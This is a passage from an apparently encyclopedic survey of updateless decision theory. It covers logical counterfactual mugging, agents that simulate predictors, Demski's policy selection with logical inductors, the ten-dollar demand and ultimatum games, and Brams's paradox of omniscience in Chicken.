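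An AI that gives the two possibilities equal probability accepts the bet, so it writes a program that still pays after proving that the digit is even. If the AI itself would refuse to pay in the program's place, it has a reason to replace itself with something that decides differently. One of the main arguments for UDT is that it avoids this problem.

### Logical updatelessness

To act as the program does, an agent needs logical updatelessness, which means choosing its policy as if it had not yet learned the results of its own calculations. Ordinary UDT does not have this property. Its formula for the best policy leaves out the agent's observation but includes the probability $M(\pi,h)$ of each history, with no limit on how much calculation goes into that probability. If the agent has enough computing power, $M$ is zero for every history in which the digit is odd, so the $10,000 drops out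 of the sum before the agent compares any policies.

According to one commenter on Slepnev's post, a UDT agent uses an observation to locate itself within a fixed collection of possible worlds. A calculation is different because it can show that some of those worlds were never possible, which changes the value of every policy. The commenter thought this broke UDT's assumptions and leaned towards refusing to pay.

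Slepnev was uneasy about paying as well. The digit's parity may eventually be as obvious to the program as 2 + 2 = 4, yet the program would still be making sacrifices for copies of itself in a world where the parity is different. It would also need a "logical prior", a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that it keeps however much it calculates. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for one, because if the axioms have probability 1, so does everything that follows from them, and a particular digit can't have a 50% chance of being odd.

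*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) records some attempts to construct such a prior. One gives every complete theory, consistent or not, a "quality" equal to the probability that it satisfies a randomly chosen consistency constraint. Each statement then gets the highest quality of any theory that contains it. But Omega also has to know what the agent would have done if the digit had been different, and it is hard to say what that means.

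### What the agent would have done

With a real coin, Omega can run the agent's program on the input "tails" and see whether it pays. The parity of a digit may not be an input, because the agent can calculate it. In Nesov's solution, Omega performs "surgery" on the program by replacing the part that calculates the parity with the opposite answer, then runs the altered program. This detects an agent that would pay only if the digit is odd, which is when Omega never asks for money.

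The surgery works only if Omega can find everything in the program that depends on the digit. One commenter asked what Omega would do if the game used the number 0 instead of a distant digit, because Omega would then have to simulate an agent for which 0 is odd. Nesov replied that the surgery would be harder because such a fact affects much more of an agent's thinking, but he still expected the idea to generalise. The commenter concluded that the result depends on the details of Omega's program and is more or less arbitrary.

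An agent's payoff can depend on how it does its arithmetic, because that can determine whether the surgery reaches its calculation. Suppose an agent calculates the digit before it chooses a policy. If the digit is even, it refuses to pay. If the digit is odd, it adopts a policy of paying on request, because it knows that Omega will never really ask. If the surgery misses the agent's calculation, the simulated agent still finds an odd digit, realises that any request for money must be simulated, and pays. The agent loses nothing when the digit is even and gets $10,000 when it is odd, for an average of $5,000, slightly more than an honest payer expects. If the surgery reaches the calculation, the simulated agent finds an even digit and refuses, and the average falls to zero.

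A suggestion in the comments on Slepnev's post avoids surgery by comparing proof lengths. If the digit is odd, the assumption that it is even is false and therefore implies everything, so both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" can be proved. Omega uses the statement with the shorter proof. This makes sense if the digit takes a long calculation and the agent's policy is easy to analyse. It could penalise an agent unfairly if the digit had a very short proof, but then the agent would probably have known the digit in advance and had no reason to commit to paying.

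The problem is easier to defend when Omega makes its forecast early. Suppose that at first nobody has the computing power to find the digit. Omega estimates the probability $p$ that the agent will pay if the digit turns out to be even and Omega asks. Later, everyone can compute the digit. If it is odd, Omega pays $10,000 with probability $p$. If it is even, Omega asks for $100. When the estimate is accurate, the agent expects

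$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times\$10{,}000\,p-\tfrac{1}{2}\times\$100\,p=\$4{,}950\,p,$$

so the best policy is always to pay. Nobody has to imagine different mathematics here, because Omega's early forecast is an ordinary event. The game also looks much more like Newcomb's problem with a weak predictor, since the forecast comes from someone with less computing power than the agent has when it acts.

### Deciding before the simulation

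Nesov suggested that the agent in Drescher's problem could decide using only a small part of its available time, without simulating the predictor. The predictor would then have only a short piece of reasoning to follow. Slepnev thought this might lead to a good solution but did not know how to make it precise.

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, explains in the discussion of *Predictable Exploration* (2017) why an agent that searches for proofs has difficulty choosing a policy before it finishes calculating. If a designer cuts the search off early, the agent can prove that if it one-boxed, there would be a short proof of this for the predictor to find, so it one-boxes and gets the million. But the cut-off would also apply to problems in which longer thinking helps. To stop by its own choice, the agent needs a moment early enough that the predictor can still prove what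 it does, but late enough that the agent has proved the predictor will make no false predictions. Without that proof, the agent cannot rule out getting the money from both boxes. Demski thinks such a moment is very unlikely to exist, because there are limits on how far a formal system can prove that its own proofs are reliable.

In Wei Dai's UDT 2, an agent decides how long to deliberate as part of its decision. Dai proposed UDT 2 on a mailing list in January 2011 and later reposted the proposal in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. The agent chooses which program to turn itself into and when. At regular intervals, it interrupts its mathematical reasoning and considers what would happen if it turned into each available program at that moment. One option is to keep reasoning until the next interruption.

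Dai designed this for the Prisoner's Dilemma in which a fast player simulates a slow one and then defects. Under UDT 2, the slow player can turn itself into a program $K$, which simulates both original players and cooperates if and only if both turned into $K$ before a deadline. The fast player can still run its simulation, but it learns that the slow player has become $K$ and will defect unless the fast player also becomes $K$. This knowledge gives the fast player a reason to cooperate.

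Two variants of Newcomb's problem that Dai wrote in 2010 show why an agent might want to control its thinking time. In the first, a version of the limited predictor problem, Omega simulates the agent for $10^{100}$ steps. The agent has $10^{200}$ steps available but has to stop far short of that. In the second, Omega uses $10^{100}$ steps, and any shortcuts it can find, to predict which of a million boxes the agent will choose, and it puts $1 million in every other box. The agent has $10^{50}$ more steps than Omega and benefits from making its reasoning as hard to predict as possible.

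Dai believed that UDT 2 also solved Drescher's problem, but he gave no details. The reasoning from the Prisoner's Dilemma does not carry over directly, because Drescher's predictor does not condition its forecast on the agent turning into $K$. The agent would have to settle on one-boxing at an interruption before it has worked out the forecast. If the first interruption comes later, every one-boxing program looks $1,000 worse than its two-boxing counterpart. Dai did not specify how the mathematical reasoning should work, and by the time he reposted the idea he was "not very happy with it".

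Alex Mennen's approach also lets the agent commit partway through its reasoning. The agent uses estimated probabilities for mathematical statements to calculate the expected payoff conditional on each action, and it can settle on one-boxing before it has finished simulating the predictor. Mennen acknowledged a weakness when the predictor has stronger axioms than the agent. The agent may treat its own two-boxing as evidence that the predictor's axioms are inconsistent, which would make the forecast worthless and two-boxing the right choice. He concluded that the algorithm seems to behave sensibly only if the agent does not trust itself too much. This limit on self-trust would be disastrous in problems with several steps, where an agent has to rely on its own later choices. He wanted to replace the conditional expectation with something closer to "what would happen if", but had no coherent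 way to define it.

Drescher devised a variant that makes an early decision harder. The agent must output a complete simulation of the predictor along with its choice of boxes, and it earns nothing if the simulation is wrong. It cannot show that any output is worth more than zero until it has proved some simulation correct, and by then it knows the forecast. Mennen replied that a modified agent could split its output into parts, choosing "one-box" first and filling in the simulation afterwards. To see that this is worthwhile, the agent must first prove that it will produce the correct simulation, so he suggested leaving the simulation to a subroutine that is easier to reason about. The agent would also need a rule for which ways of splitting the output to consider.

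In another variant, the simulation acts as a key, so the agent already has the forecast when it chooses between the boxes. Splitting the output does not help here, because the agent would have to disregard something it had already derived. Mennen had no good answer as to what principle would justify this.

LaVictoire's *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* describes the failure more cleanly but does not fix it. The oracles answer at once, so the agent has no early stage of reasoning in which it could choose a policy. LaVictoire mentions a finite version in which both parties search for proofs and one has a much higher limit. That version would have an early stage, but Demski's objection to stopping a proof search would apply.

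### Policy selection with a logical inductor

Demski's own proposal replaces proofs with probabilities from a logical inductor, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. One can think of it as a market in which a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the inductor's current probability for that statement. Simple programs trade the shares, and the inductor sets prices so that no program with limited computing time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A program that detects a pattern in the statements makes money until the prices reflect the pattern, which can happen long before anyone proves the statements.

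According to *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016), a good predictor of widely spaced digits of pi should assign a probability of about 10% to a digit being 7 until it has the resources to compute that digit, and then a probability close to 0 or 1. For the parity in counterfactual mugging, the probability before the predictor can compute the answer would be about 50%.

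Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, uses the inductor at two stages. Write $P_n$ for its probabilities at stage $n$, and let $f(n)$ be a much smaller number, such as $\log n$. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the inductor to stage $f(n)$.
2. Use these early probabilities to estimate the payoff of each available policy, and select the best.
3. Run the inductor on to stage $n$.
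4. Feed $P_n$ into the selected policy and take the action that comes out.

In a simplified notation, with $\Pi_n$ for the available policies and $U$ for the payoff, the selected policy is

$$\pi_n=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi_n}\;\mathbb{E}_{f(n)}\left[\,U\mid\text{the agent follows }\pi\,\right],$$

and the action is $\pi_n(P_n)$. A policy here is a program that takes the agent's later beliefs as its input. It may ignore them, as "one-box whatever $P_n$ is" does, or it may use them in full, as "take the action that $P_n$ rates highest" does. The agent can therefore think for a long time and benefit from it, as long as the early stage can tell in which problems later knowledge will help.

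On rare occasions the agent follows a random policy instead. Otherwise it might believe that taking $10 instead of $5 would end badly, never try it, and never find out it was wrong. The choice on these occasions is unpredictable at stage $f(n)$, but anyone who can run the inductor for longer can predict it. This matters in Newcomb's problem, where an agent that usually two-boxes and sometimes one-boxes unpredictably will find the opaque box empty and conclude that one-boxing doesn't pay. It has to learn what happens when the predictor can predict the change.

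The number of available policies also has to grow slowly. With too many, the one with the highest estimate may simply be the one the agent has overestimated most. If the list grows slowly enough, trading programs can correct this error by betting that the top-rated policies are overpriced.

Policy selection handles both of the main cases. In counterfactual mugging, the agent comes to choose to pay if the inductor cannot compute the digit by stage $f(n)$. Demski models the weak predictor as running the same kind of inductor to a stage $g(n)$ lower than $n$. The agent eventually calculates the predictor's exact forecast, but it selected its policy at $f(n)$. If $f(n)$ is sufficiently small compared with $g(n)$, the predictor can repeat that selection and respond to it. The agent therefore selects one-boxing and keeps to it after learning the forecast.

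The best policy depends on how the predictor fills the box. If the amount is proportional to the probability it assigns to the agent one-boxing, the agent should always one-box. If the predictor fills the box whenever that probability is at least 95%, the agent can one-box slightly more than 95% of the time and two-box otherwise, as long as the predictor cannot tell which the agent will do on a given occasion. With the usual payoffs, this earns about $50 more on average than always one-boxing.

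The method can fail from the start, as in a case Demski calls "planting flowers". A creator builds an agent only if it will predictably plant flowers, which the agent dislikes but prefers to never having existed. The agent should plant them, for the same reason that it should one-box. But if its starting information includes axioms about itself or data from its senses, it may already know at stage $f(n)$ that it exists. It would then see only a downside to planting flowers.

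Demski believes that policy selection also fails in a problem called Troll Bridge, and that no choice of $f$ will fix it. An agent can stay where it is, for a payoff of 5, or cross a bridge, for a payoff of 10. A troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, exactly when the agent crosses because it is following a random policy. Crossing deliberately is safe. Let $S$ be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets 0". Demski's sketch of a proof runs roughly as follows:

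1. Suppose that there is a proof of $S$ by stage $f(n)$. The early probabilities then rate crossing below staying, so the selected policy does not cross.
2. If the agent crosses anyway, it must be following a random policy. The troll blows up the bridge, so $S$ is true.
3. The agent can go through these two steps itself, and so prove "if $S$ is provable, then $S$ is true". By Löb's theorem, a system such as Peano Arithmetic that proves this also proves $S$.
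4. The agent therefore proves $S$ and stays off the bridge, except when it is following a random policy.

A slowly growing $f$ only delays this result, because $f(n)$ eventually becomes large enough for the agent to find the proof. Demski had not checked the sketch in detail. The researcher Paul Christiano doubted it and asked what would happen if a trader holding 90% of the market's wealth wanted to cross. Demski expected that trader to lose its money as soon as the inductor began to prove that crossing was bad.

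### How long to think first

Even where policy selection works, Demski calls it "just a dirty trick", because the outcome depends entirely on $f$ and the method provides no way to choose it.

| When the agent fixes its policy | Mugging on a digit of pi | Newcomb's problem with a weak predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Before its beliefs are reliable | May misjudge the stakes or Omega's honesty, so it could pay or refuse | May not see how the forecast depends on its policy, so it could do either |
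| With reliable beliefs, before the key calculation | Gives each parity 50%, pays, expects $4,950 | One-boxes, gets $1,000,000 |
| After the key calculation | Knows the digit is even and refuses | Knows the forecast, two-boxes, gets $1,000 |

Demski pointed out that the inductor's first beliefs are too poor to recognise a mugging, so the agent cannot look for muggings at the very beginning and settle its response to each one then. A slower $f$ lets the agent pay on digits that are easier to compute, but it also makes the agent trust cruder beliefs about everything else.

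Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that this trade-off is fundamental. Learning a digit of pi may help an agent in many situations it cannot foresee, and knowing the digit may cost it money in others. If the agent knew exactly where the digit would be useful, it could plan to compute the digit for that purpose and then forget it. But it usually doesn't know which situations are coming or which facts will matter in them.

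Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use, because the same problem arises for that decision. If the decision depends on everything the agent has learned, the agent has already updated. Otherwise, the agent is still ignoring information.

Adding more stages runs into the same difficulty. In a comment on Demski's post, Richard Ngo suggested running the inductor to stage $f(f(n))$ and using those beliefs to decide how to choose the policy with the beliefs at $f(n)$. Soto and Demski had tried something similar in joint work. Soto found that extra stages give more protection against harmful knowledge, but also make the first decision depend on even less reliable beliefs. How fast $f$ should grow remains an open question, and Soto thinks it has no general answer. An agent could choose the right rate only if it already knew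 which facts it should update on.

Some facts are safe to learn, though. Suppose Omega pays $2 if a certain bit is 1 and asks for $1 if it is 0, on the usual terms. The agent can first look at another bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which matches Omega's bit 75% of the time. Always paying is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times\$2-\tfrac{1}{2}\times\$1=\$0.50.$$

An agent that looks first can refuse whenever the other bit is 0, and pay whenever it is 1. Its expected payoff is

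$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times\left(0.75\times\$2-0.25\times\$1\right)=\$0.625,$$

so looking is worth 12.5 cents. This holds only if Omega leaves the other bit unchanged when it asks what the agent would have done. If Omega changes both bits to 0, the simulated agent refuses and the real one never gets its $2. The agent should therefore learn whatever Omega keeps fixed, and choose its policy before learning the rest. It still has to find out what Omega keeps fixed, and it may have to do some of the dangerous thinking to get there.

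In later remarks, Nesov describes the problem as a choice about what to forget. Original UDT picks a policy from a position of maximal ignorance, but an agent that forgets too much cannot compute a good policy or even write one down. An agent that forgets less has to choose how much to forget. Nesov compares this to choosing which of several more ignorant agents to follow. The agent must choose based on what kind of agent each one is, without previewing the decision it will make, because a preview would bring back the knowledge the agent was trying to set aside. Soto likewise describes a range of partly updateless theories. They cannot all be ranked from less to more updateless, because two theories can each ignore something that the other takes into account.

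Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed related decision theories, objected to Soto's picture of agents that are afraid to learn. In his view, an updateless agent can learn anything safely, because it responds to new information in the way its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed that updatelessness is exactly right for an agent that only wants to do as well as possible according to its prior. But he worries about the prior itself, because an agent that fixes its policy early may be stuck with bad beliefs in a complicated world, and if several agents commit early based on different beliefs, their commitments may clash.

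## Dividing ten dollars with a player who can simulate you

In Newcomb's problem, the agent is trying to make money, while the predictor follows a rule for filling a box and has no stake in the result. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, taken from Slepnev, in which both players want the money but only one can simulate the other.

### The human who writes 9

A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10 without showing it to the other. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. For example, if they write 4 and 3, they receive $4 and $3, and neither gets the remaining $3. If the numbers add up to more than 10, both players get nothing.

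The agent can fully simulate the human, but she cannot simulate the agent. She doesn't quite know how UDT works, but she has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. She reasons that if she writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1, so she can safely write 9. She writes 9, and the agent writes 1.

Proof-based UDT gives this answer because the agent can trace the human's reasoning and prove that she writes 9. It can then prove that writing 1 earns it $1 and that any other number earns it nothing.

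Soares and Fallenstein call the result "uncomfortable". They say it is almost as if the human's inability to predict the agent gives her an "epistemic high ground" or a "first mover advantage". The second phrase is a standard one for games in which whoever moves first gains because the other player has to adapt. Neither player here sees the other's number, but predicting a number reliably is as good as seeing it. The first phrase is more paradoxical, because one would expect the player who knows more to have the high ground. Here the agent adapts its number to the human's, and she can't do the same because she has no way to find out what its number is.

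Soares and Fallenstein are bothered that greater predictive power can harm an agent. They present the game as a case in which UDT picks the wrong policy even if it can prove the outcome of every policy. Slepnev has called it the "stupid winner paradox". He notes that two superintelligences playing each other could presumably agree to take $5 each, yet either would get only $1 against a human who demands $9. The agent still gains $1, so it "loses" only compared with the human or with what it might have earned.

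### Twelve equilibria and a leader

Economists call this a demand game. Its Nash equilibria are the pairs of numbers in which neither player could earn more by changing only their own number. If the two numbers add up to less than 10, either player could have asked for more and received it, so no such pair is an equilibrium. If they add up to more than 10, both players get nothing, and anyone whose opponent wrote 9 or less could have earned at least $1 by asking for less. The only exception is 10 with 10, where neither player can earn anything by changing their number alone. That leaves the eleven pairs that add up to exactly 10, plus 10 with 10. (These are the pure equilibria, in which nobody chooses at random.)

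The game has so many equilibria that the payoffs alone do not determine who should get what. Two players who knew nothing about each other might settle on 5 and 5 because the even split stands out. But an agent that can predict the human's number $m$ will give its best reply, which is $10-m$ for any $m$ from 0 to 9, so the human chooses the equilibrium by choosing $m$. This makes her the leader and the agent the follower. As one LessWrong commenter remarked, the result would be the same if she showed the agent her number and left the room.

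If the human could count on the reply $10-m$, she would write 10 and take everything. But an agent that foresees a 10 gets nothing whatever it writes, so it has no reason to prefer 0. If it picked one of the eleven numbers at random, the human would earn $10 with probability 1/11, or about 91 cents on average. Writing 10 is better than writing 9 only if she is more than 90% sure that the agent would respond with 0. Against a 9, the agent earns $1 by writing 1 and nothing by writing any other number, so 9 is the highest demand it has a reason to accept. If the players could write amounts in cents, the same reasoning would lead her to demand $9.99.

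The human also makes a correct forecast, but it is about something different from the agent's. She forecasts how the agent's number will depend on hers, which requires only a general idea of the agent. The agent forecasts her actual number, which will not change in response to anything the agent writes. Another commenter overlooked this difference and concluded from the human's correct forecast that both players are perfect predictors and that the real difference between them lies elsewhere.

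### The same game with three dollars

We can use a smaller version of the game to ask how good the predictor has to be. In *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by Gram_Stone, the players write numbers from 0 to 3 and get nothing if the total exceeds 3. Writing 0 never earns anything, and writing 3 earns something only against a 0. Without those two options, the game fits in a small table, which lists the human's payoff first.

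| | Predictor writes 1 | Predictor writes 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human writes 1 | $1, $1 | $1, $2 |
| Human writes 2 | $2, $1 | $0, $0 |

Gram_Stone treats this as a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which writing 1 is cooperating and writing 2 is defecting. A commenter objected that defecting is not always the better move, since a player whose opponent will write 2 should write 1. The commenter thought the game belonged with Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Someone else replied that it isn't quite Chicken either. A driver who swerves would prefer the other to swerve as well, but a player who writes 1 gets $1 whether the other writes 1 or 2.

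Chicken is still the more useful comparison for understanding the predictor. In Dai's Prisoner's Dilemma, the fast player defects whatever it foresees, so its opponent gains nothing by being predictable. In the ten-dollar game, as in Chicken, the best reply to a greedy move is a modest one.

Now suppose that the predictor forecasts correctly with probability $p$ and gives the best reply to its forecast. A human who writes 2 earns $2 if the forecast is right and nothing if it is wrong, or $2p$ dollars on average. One who writes 1 earns $1 either way. The greedy move is therefore better only if

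$$2p>1,\qquad\text{that is, if } p>\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The human is indifferent at exactly 50%, and below that she should write 1. Only the predictor's accuracy about greedy players matters, since a modest player gets $1 even if the predictor misjudges her.

Gram_Stone concludes that UDT seems to be penalized for its accuracy against such players. The same table gives the size of the penalty, if the predictor is equally accurate about both moves and the human knows its accuracy, $p$. If $p$ is below 50%, she writes 1, and the predictor earns $2 when it is right and $1 when it is wrong, an average of $1+p$ dollars. If $p$ is above 50%, she writes 2, and the predictor earns $1 when it is right and nothing when it is wrong, an average of $p$ dollars. Its average earnings therefore rise with accuracy on either side of 50% but fall by a dollar at that threshold. A predictor known to be right 49%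 of the time earns an average of $1.49, one known to be right 51% of the time earns 51 cents, and a perfect one earns $1.

In the ten-dollar game, how accurate the agent must be for the human to gain by demanding $9 depends on what the agent does when its forecast fails. If it writes 5, the human can safely demand up to $5, but a demand for $9 succeeds only when the agent foresees it. If the agent does so with probability $p$, demanding $9 earns an average of $9p$ dollars, which is more than the certain $5 when $p$ is above 5/9, or about 56%.

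### Refusing more than half

So far the agent has worked out the human's number and then given the best reply to it. An agent that chose its policy before working out the number would have other options. Under the conceding policy, the agent always writes 10 minus the human's number. Under a refusing policy, it does the same for demands up to 5 but answers any higher demand with 5, so the total is at least 11 and both players get nothing.

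Suppose the human can tell which policy the agent follows. If its policy is to concede, she writes 9 and gets $9. If its policy is to refuse, any number above 5 earns her nothing, so she writes 5. The agent then gets $5 instead of $1, and it never has to carry out the refusal.

Some humans may write 9 regardless. Soares and Fallenstein do not calculate what a refusing policy would earn against a mixed group, but a simple model gives an idea. Let $q$ be the share of humans who write 9 whatever the agent's policy is, and suppose that the rest know the policy and respond to it. If the agent concedes, everyone writes 9 and it earns $1. If it refuses, it gets nothing from the first group and $5 from each member of the second, so on average it earns

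$$5(1-q)\text{ dollars}.$$

Refusing is better when this exceeds $1, which happens when $q$ is below 0.8. If half of all humans are stubborn, refusing earns $2.50. If nine out of ten are stubborn, it earns 50 cents, half as much as conceding.

Yudkowsky argues for refusal in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. His example is a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma between agents that know each other's source code. Each agent gets 12 points if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. One agent offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in the fourth, as long as the other always cooperates. The agent making the offer would then get 14 points and the other 9. Yudkowsky thinks the other agent should refuse, even though 9 points is better than 8. If it accepted, everyone who could read its code would make it the same offer and never the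 fair one.

Outright refusal works badly between people who honestly disagree about what is fair. If the human believes she deserves $6 and the agent insists on $5, they both get nothing. Yudkowsky's answer is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also gets less than it would have from the fair one. In the ten-dollar game, the agent might agree to take $3 if the human took $4. This wastes $3, but she would have done better by agreeing to an even split, so she has no incentive to exaggerate what she deserves. *Cooperative Oracles* later formalises the idea by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes that it does not consider exploitative.

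In the comments, Stuart Armstrong proposed a less wasteful rule, under which each player receives what the *other* considers that player's fair share. The human who thinks she deserves $6 and the agent $4 would get $5, because the agent considers that her fair share, and the agent would get $4. The objection is that exaggerating would cost her nothing. If she claimed to deserve $9, she would still get $5, but the agent would get only $1.

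### How much refusal is enough

The agent does not have to refuse every time. If it gives in to a demand for $9 with 55% probability, the human expects $4.95 from the demand, slightly less than she would get by writing 5. This figure comes from *Ultimatum Game*, a LessWrong article about a closely related game. A Proposer suggests how to split $10, and a Responder sees the offer and either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. The human who writes 9 is in much the same position as a Proposer who offers $1.

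Followers of CDT accept that $1, since rejecting it would only leave them a dollar poorer. Followers of EDT accept it too, because once the offer has arrived, their reply no longer gives them evidence about what it will be. An updateless Responder can take into account that the Proposer may have worked out its reply before deciding what to offer. The article describes Yudkowsky's suggestion that a Responder that regards $5 as fair always accept $5 or more, and accept less with a probability that makes each lower offer slightly worse for the Proposer. For example, it might accept $4 with a probability of 83%, which would give the Proposer an expected $4.98 and the Responder $3.32.

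In the model with stubborn humans, giving in 55% of the time raises the agent's average to $0.55q+5(1-q)$ dollars. This is more than the agent would earn by always conceding, as long as fewer than about 90% of humans are stubborn. For outright refusal, the threshold is 80%. The agent still gets $5 from everyone who responds to its policy, and it now gets some money from stubborn humans too.

The acceptance rates below are from one study of the ultimatum game that the article reports. The expected payoffs follow from these rates. The last column gives the highest acceptance rate, rounded down, at which asking for more than half earns the Proposer no more on average than an even split that the Responder always accepts.

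| Proposer keeps | Responders who accept | Proposer's expected payoff | Highest rate that still deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 | not applicable |
| $6 | 79% | $4.74 | 83% |
| $7 | 45% | $3.15 | 71% |
| $8 | 27% | $2.16 | 62% |
| $9 | 20% | $1.80 | 55% |

People refuse the greedier offers far more often than deterrence requires. This may be because a Proposer does not know which Responder it is facing. Suppose that most Responders accept an offer of $3 with 70% probability, so that a Proposer expects $4.90 from making it. If more than one Responder in fourteen instead accepts with 90% probability, the average rises above the $5 from an even split. The others can prevent this by refusing more often. Still, the deterrent is imperfect. About 92% of participants who did well on a test of reflective thinking accepted $4, so a Proposer who knew this would expect $5.52 from offering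 them that amount.

None of this shows that refusing is rational once the offer is on the table. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviews the standard view that it can be better to be irrational. One of his examples is blackmail. A victim who exposes his blackmailer also reveals his own secret, so once he has been threatened, he does better to pay. The blackmailer knows this, so she has reason to threaten him. A victim who would irrationally expose her is a less attractive target. On this view, the refusing agent profits from a reputation for bad decisions, but turning down the last available dollar is still a bad decision.

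The ultimatum game article replies that if refusing $1 is just a useful kind of irrationality, there is no reason to hold out for $5 rather than $9. Yudkowsky's acceptance rule explains why the Responder should stop at an even split, since a Responder that demanded more would get less from Proposers who follow a similar rule. But the rule assumes that an even split is fair, and the article acknowledges that nobody has derived it from a formal decision theory.

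### Whom a refusal deters

The human in Soares and Fallenstein's example would not notice any of these policies. She has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor and concludes that it will answer her 9 with a 1. This does not follow, because a refusing agent would predict the 9 just as accurately and write 5. She is right only because this agent concedes. If it refused, she would still reason the same way and write 9, and both would get nothing, so $q$ is 1 for her.

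It is hard to say that UDT picks the wrong policy against this human, since no policy earns more than $1 from someone who writes 9 regardless. A commenter on Gram_Stone's post suggested that the agent turn itself into a program that always writes 9, but that would fail here too, because the two 9s add up to 18.

Some participants in the LessWrong discussions dismiss the whole problem on these grounds. One of them argued that the game simply stipulates that the weak player is a rock with "$9" written on it, and that the best reply to a rock is unsurprising. Wei Dai disagreed, because he had a different human in mind. His weak player reasons that the agent she faces is not logically updateless, so it will simulate her, update on whatever she decides and give the best reply. She concludes that she should demand $9. Her reasoning depends on how the agent really makes decisions. If it were logically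 updateless and refused high demands, she would know that her first premise was false and would have no reason to demand $9. An agent that refuses high demands can therefore deter Dai's human, but not one who goes by reputation alone.

The agent could treat the two differently, since it can simulate the human and check whether her number depends on its policy. It would concede if her number doesn't depend on the policy and refuse if it does. In the model above, this would earn $1 from the stubborn humans and $5 from the others, an average of $5-4q$ dollars, which is more than it would earn by conceding to everyone or refusing everyone.

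This works as long as people don't choose to be stubborn. But an agent that concedes to the stubborn pays them $9 and everyone else $5, so anyone who can choose how to reason has a motive to stop thinking about the agent's policy. For this reason, the ultimatum game article applies the 55% limit even to a robot whose code rejects every offer below $9, provided that someone designed it. If agents gave in to such robots, players would turn themselves into robots of that kind. The limit does not apply to natural features of the environment, and nobody should turn down a field's harvest because the amount of grain is "unfair".

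People seem to make a similar distinction. When the rules of an experiment prevent the Proposer from offering more than $2, Responders are far more likely to accept $2. To make the distinction, a UDT agent has to do more than predict the number the human will write. It has to find out why she would write 9 regardless of what the agent does, and in particular whether she became that way because agents like it give in. If she did, $q$ is not a fixed share of the population, and conceding to stubborn players will increase it.

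## Chicken against a predictor and the race to commit

### The paradox of omniscience

Decades before UDT existed, the political scientist Steven Brams found that being a perfect predictor can make a player lose at Chicken to someone who predicts nothing. The result appears in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, a chapter of his book *Superior Beings* (1983). In the book and a series of articles, Brams asked how a being with supernatural powers, including omniscience, would fare in simple games against an ordinary person. He meant the results as guides to thinking about religious and philosophical questions, and claimed no empirical support for them.

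In Chicken, each of two drivers can swerve or drive straight. Brams ranks each player's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The being's rank comes first in this table.

| | Person swerves | Person drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Being swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Being drives straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

The being's best reply is the opposite of what the person does. If it foresees that the person will swerve, it drives straight and gets 4 instead of 3. If it foresees that the person will drive straight, it swerves and gets 2 instead of 1. A person who knows this expects to get 2 by swerving and 4 by driving straight, so they drive straight. The being foresees this, and its best option is to swerve.

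The person has to know that the being is omniscient. Someone who thought it was an ordinary driver would have to worry about a crash and might swerve, and the being would then get 4.

There are 78 structurally different games in which two players have two choices each and strictly rank the four outcomes. Brams finds that six of them, including Chicken, are vulnerable to the paradox. In these six games, neither player has a choice that is better whatever the other does. If the being is omniscient and the person knows it, the person gets their best outcome and the being gets something worse. In two further games, the person gets only their second-best outcome and the being does worse still, although both would prefer another outcome. They cannot reach it because, once the person had made the choice it requires, the being would switch to something better for itself and worse for the person.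 The fast player in Dai's Prisoner's Dilemma loses in much the same way.

Prediction can also help. Brams's main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, for which he calculates how reliable predictions must be to make cooperation stable. Suppose one player, the predictor, cooperates exactly when it forecasts that the other will, and its forecasts are right with probability $p$. With the payoffs used earlier, the other player expects $2p$ from cooperating and $p+3(1-p)$ from defecting, so cooperating is better if $p$ is above 3/4. The predictor benefits because it matches its forecast instead of giving its best reply, which would always be to defect.

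Both players have this incentive only if both can predict. Brams thinks this may be too much to assume of an ordinary person facing a superior being, but reasonable for two superpowers with reconnaissance satellites. *Game theory and omniscience* (2023), an article on Brams's paradox, adds that an omniscient player would avoid the "paradox of altruism", in which players who each try to do the best for the others leave everyone worse off.

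Brams resolves his own paradox by changing the rules. In his theory of moves, the players' first choices only determine where the game starts, and the players can then take turns changing them. Suppose the person drives straight and the being swerves. The being can now switch to driving straight, which gives both players their worst outcome. The person then does better by swerving, and the being ends up with 4. The person therefore can't count on keeping the 4 they started with. If both players start by swerving, neither has a reason to change, because whoever did so would set off a similar sequence that ends with the other player's best outcome.

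This works because the person's choice to drive straight is no longer final. Brams regards the being's loss under the original rules as a drawback of knowing the future, which is valuable in itself.

### A UDT agent at the wheel

A UDT agent that can simulate the other driver risks ending up in the being's position. The question came up in the discussion of Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, where one participant gave a formal definition of such an agent:

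$$\text{UDT}:=\arg\max_{a}\,\max_{u}\;\Box\left(\text{UDT}=a\rightarrow\text{utility}\geq u\right)$$

For each action $a$, the agent looks for the highest $u$ for which it can prove "if I take action $a$, my payoff is at least $u$". It then takes the action with the highest such $u$. This agent uses only lower bounds, whereas the proof-based UDT described earlier looks for proofs of exact outcomes.

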